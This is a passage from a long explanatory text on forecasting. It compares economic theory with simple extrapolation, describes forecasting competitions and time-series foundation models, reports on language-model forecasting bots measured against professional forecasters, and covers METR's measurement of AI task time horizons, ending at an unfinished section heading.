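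*Mantis* (2025) describes a neural network trained entirely on simulated epidemics and reports accurate forecasts of real diseases, including where traditional models struggle. Unlike historical records, simulations can supply thousands of outbreaks of a kind that has never occurred. But simulated people react only in ways the programmers thought of, so the network may forecast poorly when the real public reacts differently.

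## Economic series, where simple extrapolation often beats theory

Economists have theories about what moves prices and exchange rates, with equations as explicit as those of the transmission model. When they have tested these equations against the simplest forecasts available, the simple forecasts have often been more accurate. This is the strongest evidence from any field against the rule that theory has to come before statistics.

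### Exchange rates and the forecast of "no change"

The major currencies began to float freely in March 1973, and within a few years economists had several models of what determined their prices. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them, which are all versions of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m*) + a₂(y − y*) + a₃(r − r*) + a₄(π − π*) + a₅T + a₆T* + u.

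Here s is the price of the foreign currency in dollars, m the money supply and y real income, all as logarithms. The short-term interest rate is r, expected inflation is π, the accumulated trade balance is T, and u is the error. A star marks foreign values. If the American money supply grows faster than the German one, for example, the theory implies that a mark will cost more dollars. The Frenkel–Bilson model assumes prices adjust immediately and uses only money, income and interest rates. The Dornbusch–Frankel model lets prices adjust slowly and adds expected inflation. The Hooper–Morton model adds the accumulated trade balance as well.

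Meese and Rogoff fitted each model to monthly data up to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's value up to twelve months ahead. They repeated this through June 1981, adding a month of data and refitting the models each time. Their baseline was a forecast of "no change", which economists call the random walk.

Predicting next year's exchange rate from the equation requires next year's money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which must themselves be predicted. A similar difficulty had led Keyfitz to give up on theories of births. Meese and Rogoff gave the models a large advantage by supplying the actual later values. Even so, no model beat the "no change" forecast at any horizon in their main comparison. The table gives typical errors (root mean square, in percent) twelve months ahead, for versions of the models that use price levels instead of money supplies.

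| Dollar against | No change | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 13.0 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Yen | 18.3 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Pound | 10.0 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Basket of currencies | 8.7 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

"No change" was not a good forecast either, since it typically missed the yen by 18 percent within a year. A few variants of the models were slightly more accurate for one currency or one horizon, but none was consistently so. Yet the models had fitted past data reasonably well.

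A few years of data may have been too little to estimate the coefficients. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff therefore took most of the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research, and tried up to 660 combinations per model. None beat a forecast of "no change" at horizons below twelve months. At three years the best combinations roughly halved the error, but different combinations did best at different horizons, so nobody could have known in advance which to use.

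One defence of the theory is that exchange rates depend on expectations. If traders expect the pound to rise next month, they buy it now and it rises today, which leaves little to forecast. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, accepts that this might explain why exchange rates move almost like a random walk even if the theory is right. But expectations can't explain the 1983 result, because the models tested then were given the actual later values of their inputs. He concludes that the coefficients must have been unstable or the equations wrong in some other way. The theory had therefore provided an equation without a good reason to expect its coefficients to stay the same.

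### What has changed since 1983

The finding held up for a long time. The models did only "somewhat less badly" in *Was it Real?*, which extended the data to 1984. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think*, later argued that beating a random walk was too strong a test, since even a correct model would typically forecast little better than one. Rogoff replied that out-of-sample tests would remain a basic check, and was surprised that the negative results were still so robust after 25 years. He listed as exceptions that models did better over horizons of more than two years, and that the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand dollars followed the world prices of the commodities those countries export.

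Engel and Wu (2024) posed a stronger challenge in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*. They added measures of global financial stress to a conventional model and explained between 25 and 40 percent of the variation in monthly exchange rates from 1999 to 2023, for seven currencies against the dollar. In tests modelled on those of 1983, the equation was useless in the early decades but clearly had explanatory power later. They attribute the improvement to central banks' adoption of inflation targets, which left less room for self-fulfilling expectations. If they are right, the equation started to work because inflation targeting had made people's behaviour more regular.

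However, their model explains each month's exchange rate using the same month's interest rates and financial stress, so a forecaster would still have to predict those. The statistical test they used also adjusts in favour of models with many coefficients, and Rogoff had pointed out that a model can pass it even with larger errors than a "no change" forecast.

Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025), in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, used only information available at the time of the forecast and let each coefficient drift, jump or drop to zero. They report better probability forecasts than those of the random walk. So economic theory did help, but only once they let its coefficients change over time. More flexible statistics without the theory have not been enough. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) tested four machine-learning methods on the Canadian dollar,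 and none beat a forecast of no change. The methods relied mostly on recent values of the exchange rate, and their forecasts were in effect close to no change.

### A relation that lasts until policy relies on it

The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why relationships between economic variables might not last. His example was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

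Suppose unemployment actually depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For years inflation varies randomly around 2 percent, and people expect 2 percent. When inflation happens to be 0, 2 or 4 percent, unemployment is 7, 6 or 5 percent. An economist who knows nothing about expectations fits a line to these data and gets

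unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation,

which fits perfectly. The government wants unemployment of 4 percent, so it raises inflation to 6 percent and keeps it there.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Projected unemployment | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

The policy works for a year. Then people notice the higher inflation and build it into their wages and prices, until unemployment is back at its old rate and inflation is three times as high. No amount of data from the earlier period would have shown this, because expected inflation never changed during that period.

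The slope of the line can change too. In the model of Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a seller sees the price of his own goods rise and has to guess whether demand for them has increased or all prices are rising. He produces more only in the first case, so his response is proportional to

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, θ is one half. If policy makes general inflation erratic, so that σ² is nine times τ², θ falls to one tenth, and the same surprise raises production by only a fifth as much as before.

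Lucas's critique is a good argument against projecting from past data, but he aimed it at models that economists had built from theory. They based the equations in the large models of the time on theories of consumption, investment and wages, then fitted the constants to past data. Those constants reflected the policies in force when the data were collected. For example, one estimate of how a tax credit affects investment relied on the assumption that companies expected the credit to be permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that is usually absent for five years and then available for one could have about 4.5 times the effect, because companies hurry to buy machines while it lasts. Companies reason the same way in both cases, but a constant fitted under one policy is badly wrong under the other.

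His remedy for judging new policies was more theory, with models that include how people form expectations and respond to announced rules. But he wrote that his argument was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, and he praised the forecasters' record. They had in effect let the constants in their equations drift, by refitting the equations often, correcting for their latest errors and mostly ignoring data from before 1947.

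Expectations can also take years to change. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve changed its policy to bring down inflation. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, though the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift. This is consistent with Lucas's argument, since people may not have believed the new policy would last. Still, forecasts based on the old Phillips curve would not have failed immediately.

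### Forecasting thousands of series without knowing what they are

Since 1982 the statistician Spyros Makridakis has organised contests that compare forecasting methods on large collections of data, much of it economic. Most of the contests test forecasts against the latest part of each series, which contestants have not seen. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the organisers usually withheld anything that would identify the series, so contestants could not use a theory of the subject. A contestant might have had a hundred monthly figures without knowing whether they were car sales or hotel bookings.

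The first contest, M1, had 1,001 series, and the third, M3, had 3,003. In both, simple methods did as well as complicated ones or better. Many of the simple methods were kinds of exponential smoothing, which keeps a running estimate of the current level:

new level = old level + α × (latest figure − old level).

If the level is 100, the latest figure is 120 and α is 0.3, the new level, which is also the forecast, is 106. A smaller α filters out more noise but responds more slowly to real changes. Theta, the method that won M3, turned out to be equivalent to exponential smoothing plus half the slope of the past trend. Complicated methods were more likely to overfit these short, noisy series, as the polynomial did with the village's births.

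Contests that combine so many series need an error measure that doesn't depend on units. Suppose a bakery sells about 100 loaves on a weekday and 200 on a Saturday. A sensible baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which predicts the same sales as on that day last week. A forecast of no change from the day before would miss by about 100 loaves every Saturday. If the seasonal naive forecast missed by 8 loaves on average in the past, and a new method misses by 6, the new method's scaled error is 6/8 = 0.75. The fourth contest, M4, averaged this measure with a percentage error.

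The 2018 M4 forecasting competition used 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid method, in which exponential smoothing estimated the level and seasonal pattern of each series and a neural network trained on many series at once forecast what remained. The hybrid's errors were about 10 percent smaller than those of a standard combination of three smoothing methods. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat that combination, and five of them did worse than a seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast.

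Machine learning won M5 two years later. The task was to forecast daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores for the next 28 days. The winner, a student, combined several models made of decision trees, and his errors were about 22 percent smaller than those of the best standard smoothing method. Only 7.5 percent of the 5,507 teams beat that method. The series were closely related, so a model could learn from thousands of products how sales change before a holiday. The contestants also had prices, a calendar of events and the days on which customers could spend food benefits. Somebody at Walmart or among the organisers knew that these things affect sales, but the contestants did not need a theory of why people buy more food on benefit days.

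### Why bread sales are easier to forecast than share prices

Grid operators routinely forecast tomorrow's electricity demand to within a few percent. This counts against Rehak's argument, which implies that sales should be hard to forecast because they are social data, as electricity demand also is.

As with births in a large population, the separate decisions of many households add up to a stable total demand for electricity. The factors that move all households together are often the time of day, holidays and the temperature, and forecasters know the first two exactly and the third quite well. Working hours, school terms and shop opening times change slowly, and when they change suddenly, forecasters can limit the errors by making a new forecast every day. During the lockdowns of spring 2020, weekday demand in parts of Europe came to resemble Sunday's. The old forecasts failed, but a few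 days of new data were enough to show the pattern. Demand in twenty years is harder to predict from past data because it depends on how many people buy electric cars and how many data centres companies build.

Finally, nobody gains by making the pattern disappear. A household has no reason to cook earlier just because the grid operator expects it to cook at six. But if investors discovered that shares always rose on Fridays, they would buy on Thursday, and the Friday rise would vanish.

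The M6 contest tested this on financial markets from March 2022 to early 2023. Every four weeks, teams had to give the probability that each of 50 American shares and 50 funds would end up in the best fifth of the hundred, the second fifth, and so on. The score for one share was

(1/5) × sum over j = 1 to 5 of (Fⱼ − Oⱼ)²,

where Fⱼ is the forecast probability that the share finishes in one of the lowest j fifths, and Oⱼ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score. Giving every fifth a probability of 20 percent scores 0.16 on average. Always being certain of the best fifth, without any real information, scores 0.40.

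Only 38 of the 163 teams that entered at the start beat the equal-odds forecast, and only three did so in all twelve months. Eleven beat both that forecast and a portfolio that held all hundred assets equally. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2024) found that forecasts close to the average had a slight advantage and that bolder ones tended to overfit the past. A team could gain a little without knowing which way any price would move. For example, a quiet bond fund seldom has the best or the worst return of a hundred assets. If its true odds of landing in each fifth of the ranking are 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent, forecasting those odds scores 0.120 on average, compared with 0.128 for equal odds, where lower is better.

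Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge that one year of data can't settle whether anyone can beat the market in the long run. They also describe how Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, grew much faster than the American stock market from 1965 to 2002, and then about as fast as the market until 2022. They think a major reason it lost its lead is that other investors had learned his methods. In 2002, a statistician would have had 38 years of evidence for a pattern that was about to end, while investors were copying Buffett because of that same record.

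### One model for every series

The neural network in M4 had learned from many series at once. Time-series foundation models take this further. A developer trains one large network on a huge and varied collection, such as road traffic, web visits, sales and temperatures, and people then apply it to new series without any further training. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes how these models borrow their recipe from language models. In a typical version:

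1. The program divides each series by its own average size. Sales of 5, 10 and 15 loaves and of 5, 10 and 15 million cars both become 0.5, 1 and 1.5.
2. It cuts the series into short pieces, or rounds the values to a fixed list of levels, which serve as the "words".
3. The network learns to predict the next piece from the earlier ones, over billions of examples.
4. Given the recent past of a new series, it predicts the next piece, adds that to the series and continues.

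The network receives no information about the subject, such as whether the series is about bread or cars, unless somebody adds it. Even without that information, the best of these models in late 2025 had errors roughly 30 percent smaller than the seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 23 datasets.

The training data can make such results look better than they are. Developers collect almost every public series they can find, including the standard test sets, so a model may have been trained on the values it is tested on. GIFT-Eval's ranking marks models whose training data overlap with the test. Removing the test series is not always enough, because a network trained on other shops' sales from spring 2020 can learn the effect of the lockdowns even if the test shop's sales were left out. A clean test requires all the training data to end before the forecast period.

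Simple methods still win some comparisons. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, tested a program that copies from the recent past, much as weather forecasters once searched their archives for an analogue. It beat leading foundation models on turbulence, heartbeats and several chaotic systems, using a tiny fraction of the computation. The foundation models often seemed to be copying too, but less well. These were physical systems, and close matches are easy to find in those with few effective dimensions, so the result doesn't show that copying would beat the models on sales.

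Long horizons are another weakness. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), a foundation model accurately forecast a regular combination of waves for 1,600 steps, but its accuracy fell steadily as the forecast lengthened to 6,400. A classical method that fits repeating waves could have continued the pattern indefinitely.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, offer a mathematical reason. As in the circle example, infinitely many curves agree on the data and differ outside it, and what a network does there depends on the functions it is built from. They consider networks built from S-shaped functions such as tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and then flattens out. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(5) is 0.9999. A network built from such functions must also flatten out far from its training data, at an exponential rate.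 It can fit ten cycles of a wave and still end in a horizontal line, whereas a physical equation for the wave keeps oscillating.

The proof is sound for these simple networks when the input is time itself. Foundation models take recent values as input, so the passing of time does not by itself carry them outside their training range, and most use other building blocks. Dakhmouche and Gorji base their claim that foundation models lose to simple rules over long horizons on other researchers' tests with cloud computing data. Their own remedy, combining several networks of different depths, reduced the squared error on a continued sine wave from 1.17 to 0.08, but on electricity data only from 15.0 to 11.5 at the shortest horizon and from 12.2 to 12.0 at the longest. They did not compare either network with a seasonal naive forecast.

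### How little does a forecaster need to know?

These successes do involve some subject knowledge, as a defender of "theory first" can point out. Somebody chose the series, decided how far ahead to forecast and knew that sales vary with the day of the week and the time of year. But this knowledge is limited. The contestants in M4 knew whether a series was monthly or hourly, so they knew to look for a cycle of 12 months or 24 hours, and they didn't need to know what caused it. Such knowledge counts as theory in the first of the three meanings of "theory first", although it supplies no equations.

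Even a little subject knowledge can make a decisive difference to a forecast. Easter fell on 20 April in 2025 and on 5 April in 2026, so a program that copied last year's sales by date would have forecast the bakery's Easter rush about two weeks late. The baker can prevent this error with a calendar, without understanding why people eat more cake at Easter.

A baker needs more than the seasonal pattern in his past sales to predict what would happen if he raised his prices. Suppose he has always charged more in the week before Christmas, when the shop is full anyway. In his records, high prices go together with high sales. A model fitted to those records could forecast December very accurately, but it would also project that charging more in February would bring in more customers. To find out what a higher price would do in February, he needs to know why people were buying in December, or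 he has to try it.

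## Language models forecasting world events

If the council announces that it will close the street outside the bakery, a numerical model of bread sales can't use that news unless somebody turns it into a number, but a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can read the notice. The best forecasting systems that companies and hobbyists have built around language models now forecast elections, wars and company decisions about as well as professional human forecasters.

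The computer scientist Peter Denning had advised against using language models to forecast world events. His opinion piece *Forecasting*, in *Communications of the ACM* (Denning, 2025), starts with how engineers validate a model before trusting it. They run it many times and compare its output with what really happened. Models of computer networks, for example, calculate how much work a network gets through to within 5 percent. Using a validated model for prediction means assuming that it will still be valid in the future period and that someone can reliably project its inputs. If a company buys new servers, the engineer can read their speed from the specifications but has to estimate next year's workload. A bad estimate can make the prediction wrong by far more than 5 percent.

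The first assumption is the stability condition, and the second is the difficulty that made Keyfitz's theories of births fail. Denning thinks language models fail at the earlier stage of validation, because nobody can say exactly what the correct output is for a conversation or an essay, so the error can't be measured. Their output also contains falsehoods, because the models derive it from the statistics of text without checking whether it is true. Denning recommends plain neural networks that do not feed their output back in as input.

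Denning's two assumptions are a better test of language models that forecast events than his reasons for dismissing them. The point about essays doesn't apply to forecasts, because a question like "Will OpenAI file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026?" has a definite answer. Anyone can do the validation Denning asks for by giving a system hundreds of such questions, waiting, and counting its errors, including any that come from false statements. His advice about feedback is also hard to reconcile with his listing weather forecasting among the successes of plain networks, since GraphCast and AIFS use each six-hour forecast as the input for the next.

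### From a question to a probability

Suppose that on 1 July someone asks whether a country's finance minister will leave office by the end of September. The systems differ in detail, but a typical one works roughly like this:

1. Read the question and its resolution rules, which define what counts as a yes. If the minister resigns in September but stays on until a successor takes over in October, the rules decide the answer.
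2. Search the news. The system of the company Cassi breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them, and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Find the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If finance ministers there last two and a half years on average, about 10 percent of them leave in any three months.
4. Adjust for the particular case. A coalition party has just demanded the minister's resignation. If such demands are four times as common before a departure as at other times, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31 percent. Language models usually make this adjustment in words and not by formula.
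5. Repeat the process and combine the answers, because a language model's answer varies from run to run. If five runs give 20, 25, 31, 38 and 70 percent, the median is 31, and the odd 70 does no harm.
6. Correct for overconfidence, for instance by never going below 3 percent or above 97.

The forecasting website Metaculus has published the instructions for its own bots. The model receives the question, the rules, a news summary and the date. Before giving a probability, it must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario leading to "no" and one leading to "yes". The instructions include the "no change" baseline on the grounds that "the world changes slowly most of the time". According to Metaculus, the bot that won the spring 2025 tournament wrote separate reports on the base rate and the particular case, then made five final predictions with three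 different models.

### Scoring a probability

One forecast of 31 percent can't be right or wrong by itself, but a collection of forecasts can be better or worse than another. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Here are two forecasters on four questions:

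| Happened? | Ada's forecast | Squared error | Carl's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.00 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.00 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.00 |
| No | 20% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | 0.08 | | 0.20 |

Carl was closer on three questions out of four, but one confident mistake gave him a much worse score. Exaggerating confidence also makes scores worse on average. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70 percent and 0.30 for saying 100 percent.

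The score depends heavily on the questions. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who always says 10 percent scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any of them. Metaculus therefore compares people who answered the same questions. For two forecasters and a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is

100 × ln(p / q),

where p is the probability that the first gave to what actually happened and q is the probability that the second gave to it. If they gave it 60 and 50 percent, the first gets 18 points. The site's peer score averages this comparison over all the other participants.

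Overconfidence loses many points under a logarithmic score. A bot that gave 1 percent to something that happened, when its opponent gave 50 percent, loses 391 points. Over a tournament of 99 questions, that one mistake lowers its average by about 4 points per question. With a lower limit of 5 percent on its forecasts, the bot would have lost 230 points. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of the evidence, reports that among winning bots such limits were the feature most strongly associated with better results, although the bots that used them may also have been better for other reasons.

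### Ten professionals against ten bots

Since 2024 Metaculus has repeatedly set its professional forecasters against the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about business, politics, science and other subjects, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot could not get into the team by being lucky on the 99, and it combined each team's forecasts into one. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, announced the outcome, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, added the next round. These are the bot team's average scores against the professionals:

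| Season | Points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 (May–August) | −0.26 |

A gap of 20 points means that when the bots gave the actual outcome a 50 percent probability, the professionals typically gave it 61 percent. With a gap of 0.26 points, the professionals typically gave it 50.1 percent. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 percent of the time.

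A statistical tie doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring the margin of uncertainty ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so the professionals could have been better by several points. They had the closer forecast on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins, so the professionals were to some extent in Carl's position.

Only the best bots have caught up with the professionals. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Metaculus's own bots, which all use the simple instructions described above, had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament but did not in spring 2026. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that spring, and four did in summer.

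The Metaculus Cup is mainly a contest for people, although bots may enter without being eligible for prizes. It releases new topical questions each week for about four months. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that two people finished ahead of the best AI system in spring 2026, over roughly fifty questions. AI systems took the top two places that summer, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) noted that no AI had won before. Finishing first in such a large field, on so few questions, always involves some luck, but bots already held five of the top ten places four weeks before the Hindustan Times report. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his opinion of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with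 an AI forecasting company, so he is not neutral, but the standings support his new view.

### Other tests of 2026

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified by their unusually accurate records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores on its index as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. He explains that always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. These values fit the formula

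index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

so the best system's 68.8 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.097 and ordinary people's 62.8 to 0.138. The system removes about 30 percent of ordinary people's error.

Harford thinks the forecasts of ordinary people and ordinary language models are much closer to guesswork than to perfection, and is far more impressed that specialised systems have caught up with superforecasters. Even the best forecaster can't reach a perfect score of 100 where chance plays a part. For example, someone who correctly forecasts a one-in-six chance of a fair die showing a six scores about 63.

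ForecastBench's comparison with people is weaker than the one at Metaculus, because its superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answer different questions today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, states that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for that autumn.

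In half of the design, a program generates questions from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and answering them is close to ordinary extrapolation. The other half takes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data-series questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's became the first named system to rank above them on the market questions, which more often concern events without close precedents.

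Copying the market price is a strong baseline for market questions. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Some of the accuracy on these questions may therefore come from the people placing bets. Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, similarly objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI system tied to the market will overreact whenever the market does. It also cited the large lead that the superforecasters' colleagues held at Metaculus, but that lead has since disappeared.

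The choice of baseline also matters for forecasts of company profits. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, reports that an AI system did better than Wall Street's earnings estimates in 40 of 50 cases. A coin toss would do that well about once in 80,000 attempts. But roughly three quarters of large American companies report higher earnings than analysts estimated, so a rule that raised every estimate slightly could also win most comparisons. The system would have to beat that rule to show knowledge of particular companies.

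### Why old questions make poor tests

Waiting for events is slow, so many researchers have tested language models on questions whose answers were already known. This is not a reliable test of forecasting when the answer is in the training data. A model trained on text from 2025 has information about who won the 2024 American election, and telling it to answer as if it were 2023 does not remove that information.

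Even partial leakage can make a mediocre forecaster look good. Suppose a test has 100 past questions, and the model learned the answers to 30 of them in training. It gives those answers a probability of 95 percent, for a Brier score of 0.0025. It has to forecast the other 70, and scores 0.20 on them. The average is 0.14, although the model will score 0.20 on next year's questions.

Answers can also leak in through search, because a page dated before the event may contain later updates. Researchers can prevent this by saving thousands of web pages when they write a question and letting the model search only those. The training data may still contain the answers, so the questions must also be newer than the model, and each new model makes more of them unusable.

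*AI forecasting in 2026* found that most earlier claims that language models forecast as well as the best human forecasters came from tests on questions whose answers were already known, and that live tests had not reproduced those results. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because bots submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

### What the machines use besides past data

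These results refute the blanket claim that machines cannot forecast social events. The best systems give useful probabilities for what finance ministers and company boards will do in the next few months, even though neither group follows fixed laws. The machines have also caught up with good human forecasters, which answers an objection Rehak could raise, that forecasting as well as people do is not much of an achievement if people are bad at it. Tetlock's first large study, which Harford recounts, did find that political and economic experts were barely better than chance, but he later identified people who were much better, and the machines now match forecasters of that kind.

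The results do not show that extending a series is enough, because the forecasting systems also use subject knowledge. A system reads election rules, ceasefire terms and reports of political disputes, and its language model was trained on a great deal of writing by historians and economists. This knowledge helps it judge whether an old pattern still applies. In the dam example, a language model that found the news report could immediately stop relying on the old river figures. This does not require anyone to write down a theory of politics. Tetlock's experts had plenty of theories, and the instructions Metaculus gives its bots are mostly good habits, such as starting from what happens if nothing changes.

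Denning's first assumption, that the model stays valid, is also easy to meet over a few months. The questions in the spring tournament all had answers by May, and their rules left little room for dispute. Testing ten-year forecasts would take ten years, and by then the systems would be out of date. A good record on this season's elections is little evidence that a system can forecast the politics of 2046. Forecasts of AI progress have done badly even over short periods, as the next section describes.

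Forecasts can also alter events. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who warns that the surest way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there. A tournament forecast affects almost nothing, but a government or bank that acts on a forecast may change the outcome, as police patrols and frightened townspeople did.

Decisions usually depend on what would happen if somebody acted differently, which is harder to predict. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. An example of a conditional question is how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Even a correct answer may not show whether their victory would cause the crash, because voters may turn to the Democrats when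 the economy is already failing. The baker's December sales were misleading for the same reason.

A system could try to separate the causes by forecasting every combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. Checking the result is harder, because an election happens only once. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. This lets them see what the decision caused in the game, but it is uncertain how well a system's success there would carry over to real politics.

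## Extending the trend in AI capabilities

The best-known projection of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The projection extends a straight line on a chart of the longest software tasks that AI models can complete. If the line continues until late 2028, models will be able to complete software projects that take a skilled person two years. Nobody can check that yet, so a forecaster needs a reason to expect the line to continue.

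### How METR measures a time horizon

METR produces each point on the chart, and then the line, roughly like this:

1. It collects software tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, such as training a classifier.
2. It pays professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
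3. It runs each AI model about six times on every task.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This is the model's time horizon.
6. It plots the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates and draws a line through the leading models. A straight line means that the horizon doubles at equal intervals.

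The curve in step 4 has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and succeeded 80 percent of the time on 25-minute tasks, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures make b about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 a 25 percent chance on a nine-hour task.

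The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would often be faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

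In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It said that if the results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years. The doubling time has shortened since then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

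### When models outrun the tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, passed 98 percent of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that these successes provide almost no information about its horizon. Understanding AI explains that the model also solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. In May, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

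The November update added much longer tasks, but these are expensive to time. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in METR's January task set, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time could also change if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

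Equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume in advance that the past relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI will hold for longer tasks.

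Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no scale exists on which one more unit always means the same improvement. A horizon that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 hours grows exponentially when measured in hours but linearly when measured in doublings, and neither is obviously the right measure of ability. This is a good objection to inferring "exponential progress" from the chart, but it is weaker against a forecast that models will complete week-long tasks by a certain date, because anyone with suitable tasks can check that forecast.

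### Three projections from one working week

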